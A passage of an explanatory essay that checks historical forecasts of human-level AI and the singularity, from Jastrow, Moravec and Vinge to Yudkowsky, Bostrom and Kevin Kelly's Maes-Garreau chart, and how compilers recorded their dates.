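Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, published the essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* in *Time* magazine in the late 1970s. He predicted that in the 1990s the compactness and reasoning power of silicon intelligence would "begin to match that of the human brain". He based the date on a count of computer generations, from vacuum tubes to the chips of his own day. He expected two more generations to take about fifteen years, after which people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life".

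Jastrow put the growth of computer power at tenfold every eight years, much slower than Moravec's tenfold every five. At Jastrow's rate, closing Moravec's millionfold gap would take 48 years, until about 2026. The two men were measuring slightly different things, speed and price, but if the gap was as large as Moravec thought, Jastrow's trend could not have produced the date he predicted. Jastrow seems to have believed the gap was much smaller, since he told his readers that computers could already converse so convincingly that people did not know they were talking to a machine.

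The date of about 1995 linked to Jastrow's book *The Enchanted Loom* is harder to confirm. A palaeontologist who reviewed the book for *The New York Review of Books* in April 1982 reported only its prediction that computers would "soon" reach human capacity. Published extracts from the 1983 edition predict that a greater brain will follow ours but give no year. The *Time* essay, with its date of "the 1990s", is therefore the safer source.

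The reviewer thought enough circuits could conceivably produce wit and insight, but objected to Jastrow's use of evolution as evidence that machines would come next. The reviewer argued that computers do not breed, and that "a biological past is no sure guide to a technological future". The same objection applies to the thirty-year steps that Moravec used to reach 2010.

According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), the AI researcher David Waltz predicted in 1988 that hardware would reach human level in 2017. He thought human-level AI might take another twenty years, which puts his forecast for AI at about 2037.

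Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, estimated in 1985 that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years. He allowed another ten or fifteen years for a machine whose problem solving came near a human's in some technical professions. Together, these estimates give a range from 1996 (1985 + 1 + 10) to 2050 (1985 + 50 + 15). The range includes 2000 but spans 54 years, so listing his forecast under any single year would be misleading.

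The British writer Christopher Evans is an obvious candidate for a list of people who expected ultraintelligent machines by about 2000, given his popular book *The Mighty Micro* (1979), and he may well have made that forecast. However, no reliable text of such a passage has turned up, so its wording and predicted date can't be checked. He does not belong on the list until someone finds the passage.

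### Would the software follow?

The main objection to all of this is that a computer as powerful as a brain is useless for AI unless somebody knows how to program it. Moravec encountered this objection within weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), an unsigned note in McCarthy's computer files, doubts that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. The writer also thought existing computers might be enough if programmed well. McCarthy held the same view, so he probably wrote the note.

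The note includes a test of Moravec's claim that AI researchers already knew "brute force solutions" to most of their problems and lacked only the power to run them. By his own figures, completely processing one image on a PDP-10 takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute force solution to vision, he could have shown it working on a single picture.

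This refutes the claim about known solutions, though Moravec repeated it in his 1978 revision. His better reply was that researchers find solutions by experiment, and slow computers make experiments impractical. His own project was a vehicle that used a television camera to steer around obstacles. The program took several minutes per picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to learn whether a change had helped. At 44 hours a picture, a test on twenty pictures would take more than five weeks. He compared colleagues who wanted a theory of intelligence first to rocket builders looking for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything. The note itself concedes that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

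But this reply also weakens the case for Moravec's date. If researchers need fast computers to find the right programs, most of the search can't begin until those computers exist. Human-level AI would then come some time after the hardware, as Waltz assumed. The failed experiments could also take far more computing than running the finished program.

The hardware Moravec forecast did arrive. He reports that in 2004 a university in Virginia connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. That met his 1988 forecast for a $10 million supercomputer about six years early. If prices had been falling tenfold every five years, $6 million would have bought a trillion operations a second in 1999, roughly the power of a million PDP-10s. His 1978 hardware forecast was therefore about right too.

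No human-level AI had followed by 2004 or 2010, so having the hardware somewhere in the world was not enough, and anyone who had treated the hardware date as the date for AI was wrong. This is a less decisive test of what Moravec believed, because AI researchers were not using those machines. He had predicted the price of computing well but misjudged how much of it anyone would buy for AI. He recalled that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second from the 1950s until around 1990. Laboratories had spent the savings on smaller computers for each researcher, and in the preface to his 1998 book he wrote that in AI research "power per computer was falling".

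Researchers argued for decades about how much AI's progress depends on computing power. In an exchange published in 1998 (Hanson and Moravec), Robin Hanson pointed out that if a lack of knowledge was holding AI back, there was no particular reason to expect its abilities to track computing power. Later experience has given Moravec's view more support. New Savanna (2026) reprints a letter by Samuel Albanie, who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised systems. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power beat his approach. Albanie traces the lesson to Moravec's 1976 essay. One researcher's change of mind doesn't settle how much of AI's progress came from hardware, but the result is the kind Moravec expected, though it came 35 years after the first date he forecast.

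### What the boom of the 1980s was about

Most of the excitement about AI in the 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job, rather than human-level AI. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook on the first commercial success, R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

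Governments joined the boom after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a plan to build intelligent computers by 1991. In response, American companies set up a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The project is the best evidence that people in the boom expected something grander than R1. But "intelligent" need not mean as capable as a person, and the plan also covered chip design and better ways for people to use computers.

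The press coverage Muehlhauser found is similarly ambiguous. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI researchers were on the verge of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence. The rest described their struggle to make even simple programs work, and said it would be many more years before computer thought rose "above the idiot level". In a second article two years later, Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

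Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that the boom was mainly about useful, narrow products. The dated forecasts support him. The collection he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. All three were based on trends in computer power. The collection omits forecasts by Jastrow and Solomonoff from the same period, but neither based a date on the success of expert systems either.

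Senior researchers were also trying to lower expectations. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history", and feared that romantic hopes would again end in disappointment. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott described deep unease among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years. The panelists named the collapse they feared "AI winter".

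## Vernor Vinge and the first writers on the singularity

Vernor Vinge remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. John von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in history decades earlier, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress speeding up. Any forecast of a singularity for 2000 that used Vinge's term in his sense was therefore made in 1982 or later, at most eighteen years ahead.

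### From "soon" to a range of years

Vinge first wrote about the idea in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main passage in its entry *Singularity*. It begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge gave no year, but he added that anyone writing a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, so "soon" apparently meant within about a hundred years. The passage also compares the singularity to the centre of a black hole, so Wikipedia was right to credit him with such a remark.

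In the mid-1980s Vinge narrowed this to a lifetime. Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) quotes an afterword to the novel *Marooned in Realtime* in which Vinge told readers that they would live through the singularity if there was no general war. A twenty-year-old reader could have expected to live until about 2050. The novel sets the singularity shortly after 2210, but Vinge explained that he had slowed progress so that civilization would last long enough for a plot.

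Vinge finally gave years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA symposium at the end of March that year. It contains several statements about timing.

| Vinge's words | Event | Date implied | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Expired |
| "during the next thirty years" | Somebody or something creates it | 2023 | Missed |
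| "surprised if this event occurs before 2005" | No superhuman intelligence yet | Until 2005 | Came true |
| "or after 2030" | Superhuman intelligence exists | 2030 | Four years left |

In the body of the essay, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. This had not happened by March 2023, so the forecast was wrong. The opening sentence of the abstract, which people usually quote, is easier to defend because it predicts only the "technological means". Someone could argue that the necessary computers and methods existed in 2023 but that nobody had yet made full use of them.

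Vinge's other date, 2030, is later because he was more confident that the event would happen by then. A person can think an event more likely than not by 2023 and still not be surprised if it takes until 2028. Vinge put no numbers on either belief, but as with Amodei's two dates, a miss in 2030 would count more heavily against him than the miss in 2023.

Read literally, Vinge's sentence about surprise may never prove false, because if superhuman intelligence never arrives, it doesn't arrive after 2030 either. Vinge discussed that possibility in the same essay, so his range may apply only if the singularity happens, like the range Good gave in 1959. But he also said he believed it would happen, so a fair reader in 2031 would count its absence against him.

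Vinge added the range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it, so Vinge named fixed years. This addressed the complaint that rwallace made seventeen years later. By setting 2005 as the early limit, Vinge also implied that a singularity in 2000 would surprise him.

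### Where the range came from

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. That gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence. But he also expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If so, his range for superhuman intelligence should have been later than the range for hardware equal to the brain.

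The two ranges may be so close because AI was only one of four routes Vinge considered. The other three were that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than creating AI. A list that enters his forecast under "human-level AI" leaves out these other routes. If one of them succeeded by 2030, he would be right about the singularity even without human-level AI.

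Vinge also took seriously the chance that the singularity would never happen. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge thought that hardware progress might then level off early in the 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and that machines would never reach superhuman intelligence. He gave no probability for this.

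Later writers shortened Vinge's forecast in different ways. Broderick reports that Vinge expected the singularity "by perhaps 2025 or 2030". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* gives "2023, or 2030 at the absolute latest", though Vinge said only that a later date would surprise him. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in a 2026 archive of failed predictions, records only 2023. A compiler could derive an even earlier date, about 2013, from Vinge's remark that he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

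Vinge did not postpone the date as it approached. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given in the first year of his range, he admitted that the singularity was "a little extreme" as a scenario but still considered it the likeliest future that was not a disaster. According to the bibliography on his website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he gave a talk two years later called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

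### The enthusiasts' usual date was 2035

In the 1990s people discussed Vinge's idea on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and later on SL4, a smaller list that grew out of the same circle. Most of them would have recognised about 2035 as the predicted date of the singularity. An essay published by the Long Now Foundation calls 2035, "give or take a few years", a consensus among some enthusiasts.

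In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky traced the date to a calculation like Moravec's. Other people reached a similar year from a completely different trend. For much of history world population grew roughly as

N = C / (T − t)

where t is the year and C and T are constants. One divided by N is then a straight line that falls to zero in year T, when population would become infinite. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about systems theory, puts that point at around 2035 and immediately adds that population can't really become infinite and is already growing more slowly. Yudkowsky, who gave 2029 for the same curve, complained that people confused it with Vinge's singularity because both involved a graph and an infinity. It contains no information about machines or intelligence, so the agreement between the two methods is a coincidence and doesn't make 2035 any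 more credible.

Dani Eder's introduction to the singularity, usually dated to 1994, was one of the texts that newcomers read. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* recommends it alongside Vinge's essay. The original post has not turned up, so nobody can check its wording, but it most likely gave 2035, a date then in circulation. Worley's undated FAQ reports that "Singularitarians", people who worked to bring the singularity about, gave dates from "now" to about 2030. Those who said "now" meant that the hardware already existed and only the software was missing. The earliest actual predictions of a sudden takeoff were for 2005 to 2010.

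Some of the dates given for the singularity were jokes. Speaking in San Diego in February 1995, Vinge said that fans of the singularity had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact day was 13 May.

Broderick's own book, *The Spike*, took its title from his name for the singularity. In the first edition, in 1997, he wrote that people expected it "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". In the 2001 text, he introduces the views of Dan Clemmensen by writing that a strong case can be made that the Spike is "imminent, perhaps within a decade". Anyone searching the text for early dates could mistake this for Broderick's own prediction, but a few pages later he calls Clemmensen's date preposterous.

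### Clemmensen's forecast for 2006

Clemmensen, a systems expert who wrote on the Extropians list, made the earliest clear forecast of the singularity that can be checked. Broderick quotes his prediction that a self-improving, internet-based superintelligence would emerge "before 1 May, 2006", ten years after he wrote the paper *Paths to the Singularity*. Clemmensen mentioned the same ten-year prediction in an October 1997 message, where he called himself the most radical believer on the list.

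*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), last updated on 20 April 1996, does not support the date on its own, because it refers only to "some point in the near future". Clemmensen expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership in which a person set goals, recognised patterns and made decisions, while a computer stored information, calculated, and displayed the results as video-game-like animation. He thought this would need no breakthrough in understanding the mind. He also thought that once the partnership was slightly more inventive than any human, it could rewrite its own software and take over the internet's computers within hours.

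Clemmensen's date was so much earlier than Moravec's or Vinge's because he thought the hardware of 1996, down to the joystick and microphone, was probably good enough. In his view only a program was missing, so he didn't have to wait for hardware to improve. But he had no way to estimate how long the program would take, and nothing in the paper supports an estimate of ten years.

The economist Robin Hanson called the scenario wishful thinking, because people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any sign of a takeoff. Clemmensen's partial answer was that technology advances so fast that most of the change needed for the singularity would come in the last year before it, so it would be illogical for anyone to agree with a date set a decade ahead, including his own. On this argument, a lack of visible progress is almost no evidence against his prediction until the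 deadline arrives. But the argument requires very fast growth. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the final year supplies only 1 − 2^(−2/3), or about 37%, of the total.

He predicted an event by a fixed deadline, without conditions, and the forecast failed. It is closer to rwallace's story than anything Vinge wrote, though its deadline was more than five years after the end of 2000.

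Kevin Kelly later listed a date of 2001 for Nick Hogard, which would be even closer to 2000 if it were genuine. But no text has turned up in which Hogard gives that date, so it fails the check on wording, and the other checks cannot be done.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts and targets

Yudkowsky began writing about the singularity as a teenager and helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. He gave many dates, in different kinds of statements.

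| Statement | Year | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2008 | "Most probable time" |
| September 1999 | 2020 | Forecast if he is not running the work |
| September 1999 | 2005 | What he would like |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | "Hoped-for timeline" |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target for a project |
| January 2001 | 2020 | Late end of a range |

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, used a hardware calculation. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a later version in which computing speed matches the human brain in 2021. Machines as intelligent as people then take over the research and double their own speed in two years. Because they now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, which puts the singularity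 in 2025, though Yudkowsky added that he would like to bring it about sooner. Anyone who gives 2021 as his date for the singularity has copied the date for the hardware.

In October 1997 he told the Extropians list that the singularity could happen "any time now". A day later he explained that he had meant potential rather than probability, and that 2008 was the most probable time. He got 2008 using what he called his oddest method yet. He believed people had expected the singularity in 2035 when asked in 1980, and in 2020 by 1995, so the expected date was moving one year earlier every year. A forecast made in year t would then be for 2035 − (t − 1980), which equals t when t is 2007.5.

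Hal Finney, another member of the list, had found that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years in the future, and asked for evidence of the forecast from 1980. He was right to ask, since Vinge did not use the term until 1982. The exchange resembles the one on LessWrong thirteen years later, except that here the believer relied on undocumented old forecasts, to argue that the date was getting closer.

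In September 1999, asked about his figure of 2020, Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers would need until then if he was not in charge, and that he would like to have it done by 2005. In October, *The next 100 months* described his explicit hope for a singularity that would begin with an AI running on the world's spare computers early on 8 January 2008 and finish at 2 p.m. Eastern time.

Yudkowsky kept the distinction in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document announced on New Year's Day 2000. It set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", for building an AI that could improve itself to superhuman level. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He chose it because he feared that somebody would destroy humanity with molecular-scale machines before such an AI existed, and he thought 2010 was probably the deadline for building the AI first. A target is the date by which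 someone wants to finish. Missing it shows that the project failed or ran late, but is little evidence of how well the person predicts.

A year later a reader recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he now thought he knew how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by three or four orders of magnitude, because neurons are so slow that the brain needs vast numbers of them to do a simple series of steps. Another reason was a change in the question he was asking, not in the evidence. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a pension and started asking how soon he had to act. The first question calls for a late date, by which the singularity will almost certainly have happened, and the second for an early date, by which it might have happened.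 Part of the apparent move from 2035 to 2008 is therefore a move from the late end of his range to the early end.

Kelly's list also gives 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction. Yudkowsky later explained that he would once have given a range of 2005 to 2020, which he got by widening his real guess of about 2008 to 2015 until dates outside the range seemed unlikely. By that account, he did not expect the singularity before 2005, so listing that year as his prediction reverses its meaning, as with Vinge's date.

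None of this makes him a good forecaster. The year he considered most probable passed without a singularity, as did the last year in his range. In January 2001 he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", which was badly overconfident. He has since written on his website that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That is a good reason not to cite these dates as his current opinion, but they remain part of the record. His dates also got earlier as the years passed, the opposite of the pattern in rwallace's complaint.

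### Kurzweil, and a list made for another purpose

Ray Kurzweil became the best-known forecaster of the singularity, and the date he predicted for it, 2045, was later than most of those on the mailing lists. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave 2029 as the date a computer would pass the Turing test, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports the same date from his 2005 book.

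All the statements so far come from people who were promoting the singularity or collecting remarks about it. Elon University keeps a database, built with Pew, of early-1990s statements about the internet and its effects. Its compilers were not looking for failed AI forecasts, so it offers a small check on how people discussed the subject at the time. The entry for Vinge comes from a 1995 interview in *Wired* and gives no date for his prediction. Vinge says that "if we ever succeed" in making machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would soon follow and the human era would end.

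The magazine was less careful in its headline, where it announced that Vinge believed machines were "about to rule the human race". A reader who remembered only the headline could easily think he expected the singularity within a few years. The database also has errors. It dates the interview to 1 January, although the web address it gives is for the June issue, and it gives two different years for Vinge's book *True Names*. Its compilers chose an undated quotation and left out the range of years he had published two years before, so even neutral compilers can omit a forecast's date as well as exaggerate it.

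### How many named 2000?

No forecast that used the word "singularity" and dated it to 2000 passes all five checks. If "about 2000" includes dates up to 2006, only Clemmensen's forecast passes. The dates from Vinge (2005) and Yudkowsky are lower limits or hopes rather than forecasts, and Hogard's date of 2001 has no source.

Someone may still have made such a forecast. Early discussions took place on mailing lists and personal websites, and much of that writing has disappeared. Clemmensen himself wrote in January 2002 that *Paths to the Singularity* was lost, but it survives on the SL4 list because Broderick had kept a copy and posted it that evening. Some people were certainly impatient. A contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* in 1994 mocked people who talked excitedly about the singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

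But the mailing lists provide some evidence that a forecast for 2000 would have been unusual. In 1997, Clemmensen claimed to be the most radical believer, and his deadline was nine years away. Yudkowsky disputed the claim, but he considered 2008 the most probable date. If a well-known member of the list had been expecting the singularity in 2000, one of them would probably have said so.

The answer changes if the search includes forecasts that don't use the word "singularity". Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of 2000, and such a machine would have brought about what Vinge later called the singularity. Vinge quoted Good's forecast in his 1993 essay, so someone who read the essay could remember a prediction of the singularity by 2000 and be wrong only about the name.

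The rest of rwallace's sequence may have an equally simple origin. *The Plan to Singularity* gives two dates together for a single project, 2005 as the preferred date and 2010 as the target. Someone who remembered both dates but not their source could easily mistake them for a failed prediction and its replacement.

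## Kevin Kelly's 2007 list of singularity dates

The early singularity dates someone offered in the 2010 exchange (2001, 2004 and 2005) came from a chart Kevin Kelly published in 2007. Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, made it to find out whether forecasters choose dates that would let them live to see the singularity, not to record when people had expected it. A date can be wrong by decades without changing the answer to his question, so the chart is a poor source for the dates themselves.

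### Maes's talk and Kelly's chart

Kelly tells the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, now usually called mind uploading. All of them were men, and Maes suspected that women felt the wish less because they could give birth. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. Brooks wrote that "the years matched up for each of them".

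Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or what they had said. A match for every person would be remarkable, and the only evidence for it here is Brooks's recollection.

Fourteen years later, Kelly and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the singularity they could find and charted them against the forecasters' birthdates. The predicted event was now the singularity instead of uploading. Kelly treated the two as nearly the same because Maes's colleagues expected the first superhuman AI to immediately work out how to upload people. But many people who expect a singularity don't plan to be uploaded.

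Kelly also drew on Joel Garreau, a journalist who thought that people tend to place any technology that seems achievable within their own lifetimes. He named his conclusion after both of them. The Maes-Garreau point is the last year in which a prediction can come true while the forecaster is still alive, which Kelly set at one year less than life expectancy:

Maes-Garreau point = year of birth + life expectancy − 1

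Under the Maes-Garreau law, "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall at or before that point. Kelly admitted he had not checked the law against many other predictions.

### Half of the cases

Kelly reported that in half of the cases the forecaster expected the singularity before dying, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. His own count does not support the law as he worded it, because the law requires "most" cases, not half.

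Assuming a 100-year lifespan also makes the test very easy to pass. A forecaster aged 40 passes with any date in the next 59 years. Between 1976 and 1988, Moravec, born in 1948, gave dates ranging from 1986 to 2038, and all of them pass. His expected lifespan can hardly explain a spread of more than fifty years. Maes's version, in which the date falls near the forecaster's seventieth birthday, was much easier to refute.

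Forecasters could also fit the law by agreeing with each other. Kelly gave 2040 as the average date for the singularity, and on his assumption anyone born in 1941 or later could name that date and fit the law. To show that lifespan matters, he would have needed to find that older forecasters named earlier dates than younger ones did at the same time.

In his best-known example, Kelly wrote that baby boomers, born around 1950 with a life expectancy of about 80, have a Maes-Garreau point of exactly 2040, when people also expected several other upheavals. But by his own definition, the point should be 2029 (1950 + 80 − 1).

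Kelly offered a second explanation that doesn't involve hope of immortality. If technology changes so fast that people can't imagine the world after their deaths, they will forecast only what they can picture, and most of that will fall within their lifetimes. We can't tell from his chart whether this or wishful thinking explains the pattern.

### The entries on the chart

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on LessWrong, who called the data "terrible quality" and said the date was misleading for every person on the list the commenter knew. Kelly had given no references. The table lists some of his dates with the commenter's objections and the year each forecaster turns 100.

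| Forecaster | Kelly's date | Objection | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2004 | He spread his probability over the whole century and beyond | 2073 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2005 | It was the low end of a range, which he later disavowed | 2079 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2045 | He expected brain emulation and life extension in the decade before | 2048 |
| Marvin Minsky | 2070 | He had also said "5 to 500" years | 2027 |

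The objection about Kurzweil is the most relevant to Kelly's question. If forecasters want to survive, the date that matters is when technology can keep them alive, and Kurzweil expected that before the singularity. The commenter also complained that Kelly had misspelled Robin Hanson's name and given a date that grossly misrepresented Hanson's writing, which was free to read online.

Most of these corrections don't change Kelly's count. Yudkowsky passes with either 2005 or 2020, and Kurzweil passes with 2045 or any year in the decade before. The exception is Minsky, who fails with 2070 but would pass with the low end of his range. Kelly used the low end for Yudkowsky, so he did not apply the same rule to everybody.

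The missing names could have changed the count more. The commenter asked why Turing and Good were absent, and listed Daniel Dennett, Stephen Hawking, Richard Dawkins, Douglas Hofstadter and Martin Rees as people who had predicted that superintelligent AI would arrive long after they had probably died. The commenter gave no references for these predictions either. Kelly's search may have missed anyone who did not use the word "singularity", and people who think it is more than a century away have less reason to mention it.

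Some of the forecasts Kelly omitted would have supported his case, though. Good was born in December 1916 and was 84 at the end of 2000, so his most famous forecast fits the law. Turing's forecast for 2000, when he would have turned 88, also fits, but his 1952 forecast of "at least 100 years" does not.

### Where Bostrom's 2004 came from

The date beside Bostrom's name most likely comes from Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where 2004 is a date for hardware. Bostrom, a philosopher, adopted Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second as the least a computer would need to match a brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 trillion. Closing that gap takes

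log₂(100 / 1.5) ≈ 6 doublings

which is about six years if speed doubles every twelve months and nine if it doubles every eighteen. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. If a computer had to simulate every neuron separately, he thought it would need a thousand times more power, and that the wait would last until 2015 to 2024.

He added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. Somebody would also have to write the software, which he thought could imitate the way the brain learns. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to understand the basic principles well enough. So even his most optimistic figure for the hardware did not imply that he expected superintelligence in 2004.

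The hardware forecast was roughly right. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, more than twice Moravec's figure. Kelly listed 2004 as a date for the singularity, which made the forecast look as if it had failed.

Bostrom was vaguer about superintelligence itself. In his abstract, he says he will outline "the case for believing" that it will arrive in the first third of the century, or by about 2033. In March 2008 he added a note that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Kelly made his list before that note appeared, but he could have read the abstract or *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), which argues that human-level AI might well appear within the next half century.

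Boys Who Cried AI's *Nick Bostrom*, compiled later, lists the 1998 paper under 2033 and marks the forecast as open. The two compilers therefore took dates 29 years apart from the same paper, and Bostrom gave neither as the year by which he thought superintelligence was more likely than not.

### How to reduce a distribution to one date

Someone who is unsure when AI will arrive has a probability distribution, a set of chances for different years. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2015, 40% by 2033, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, with the remaining 25% covering later dates and "never". Someone compiling a list of predictions could record 2015 as the earliest date with a serious chance, or 2050 as the median. These figures don't give a year by which the forecaster is 90% sure. There may be no average date either, because "never" has no year to average.

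A compiler can choose any of these measures, as long as they use the same one for every forecaster and tell readers which it is. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) explained in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that Armstrong used the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance or, if the forecaster gave a range, its midpoint, rounded down. This is fairer than picking the low end, but it works badly for very wide ranges. The midpoint of Minsky's "5 to 500" years is 252 years, but he may have been thinking in multiples, in which case the middle is 50 years, which is ten times 5 and a tenth of 500.

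The midpoint rule is also sensitive to small differences in wording. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet the rule could place their predictions 50 years apart.

AI Impacts therefore records up to two years for each statement: the latest year by which the forecaster has said or implied that AI is less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they have said or implied that it is more likely than not. A reverse prediction supplies only the first, so Bostrom's 2008 note would be recorded as "less likely than not by 2033". This method can also mislead, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded under 3000, even if they expect it much sooner.

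The LessWrong commenter wanted to avoid the problem by asking people directly. In a serious study, researchers would email living forecasters and ask for an interval, such as the two dates between which they were 80% confident an intelligence explosion would begin. The researchers would also choose forecasters for a reason such as their knowledge of AI, rather than for having made a striking prediction.

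### The chart as evidence in 2010

The person who cited Kelly's list in the 2010 exchange passed on the three dates as predictions of when the singularity would appear. None of the dates is reliable, because Hogard's has no known source and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky expected a singularity in the year listed for him.

The reply had picked out the dates closest to those in rwallace's complaint, which was reasonable, since somebody had asked for examples. But the average date for the singularity in Kelly's post is 2040, so anyone who saw only the reply would get a very different impression from someone who read the post. The full post is evidence against the idea that people generally expected the singularity around 2000.

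### Later tests of the law

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a larger collection of AI forecasts. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted date. Twelve of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years that their graph covers, thirty on either side of death, about nine (17%) would have fallen within that ten-year window. Twelve is not much more than nine, so the dates do not cluster around the end of the forecaster's life.

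This counts against the pattern Maes described, but it doesn't refute Kelly's law. Armstrong and Sotala define the law as predicting that AI will arrive towards the end of one's own lifetime, whereas Kelly required only that the predicted date fall within that lifetime. A 40-year-old's prediction of AI in ten years fits Kelly's law but counts as a miss in Armstrong and Sotala's test.

People also confuse the two versions when they judge their own forecasts. One LessWrong reader found Kelly's essay disturbing because the date they had predicted for uploading was so close to their expected death. That date was actually ten or twenty years after their expected death, so it doesn't fit Kelly's law and would also have fallen outside Armstrong and Sotala's window.

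AI Impacts used an edited version of the same collection to ask whether age affects the horizon. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, then

horizon = life expectancy − age

and each extra year of age should shorten the horizon by a year. The correlation between the two would be close to −1. A weaker version, in which people pick at random from the years they have left, would still produce a correlation of about −0.5 among forecasters aged 30 to 70 who expect to live to 80. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost exactly zero.

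AI Impacts treats this as evidence against a bias towards dates within one's own lifetime. It is better evidence than the 22% because it tests whether age makes any difference, but it isn't conclusive. A few extremely distant forecasts pull the collection's average date about thirty years past its median, and outliers like these can hide a modest correlation.

Kelly's law could still be true even if age has no effect on forecasts. If everyone expected AI in twenty years, the correlation with age would be zero, but the forecasts of everyone under about 60 would still fit the law. The observed correlation does make it less likely that forecasters choose dates because of their own mortality. That conclusion is limited because the law covers only "favorable" predictions, and neither test separated people who looked forward to AI from people who feared it. Both tests also used forecasts of human-level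 AI, so Maes may still have been right about the colleagues who hoped to upload themselves.

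## The database of 95 AI forecasts

Kevin Kelly published his dates without references or a rule for choosing them. Armstrong and Sotala explained how they had chosen each date in their larger collection and put the data online. Other people could then check their work, and one of them found a serious mistake.

### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

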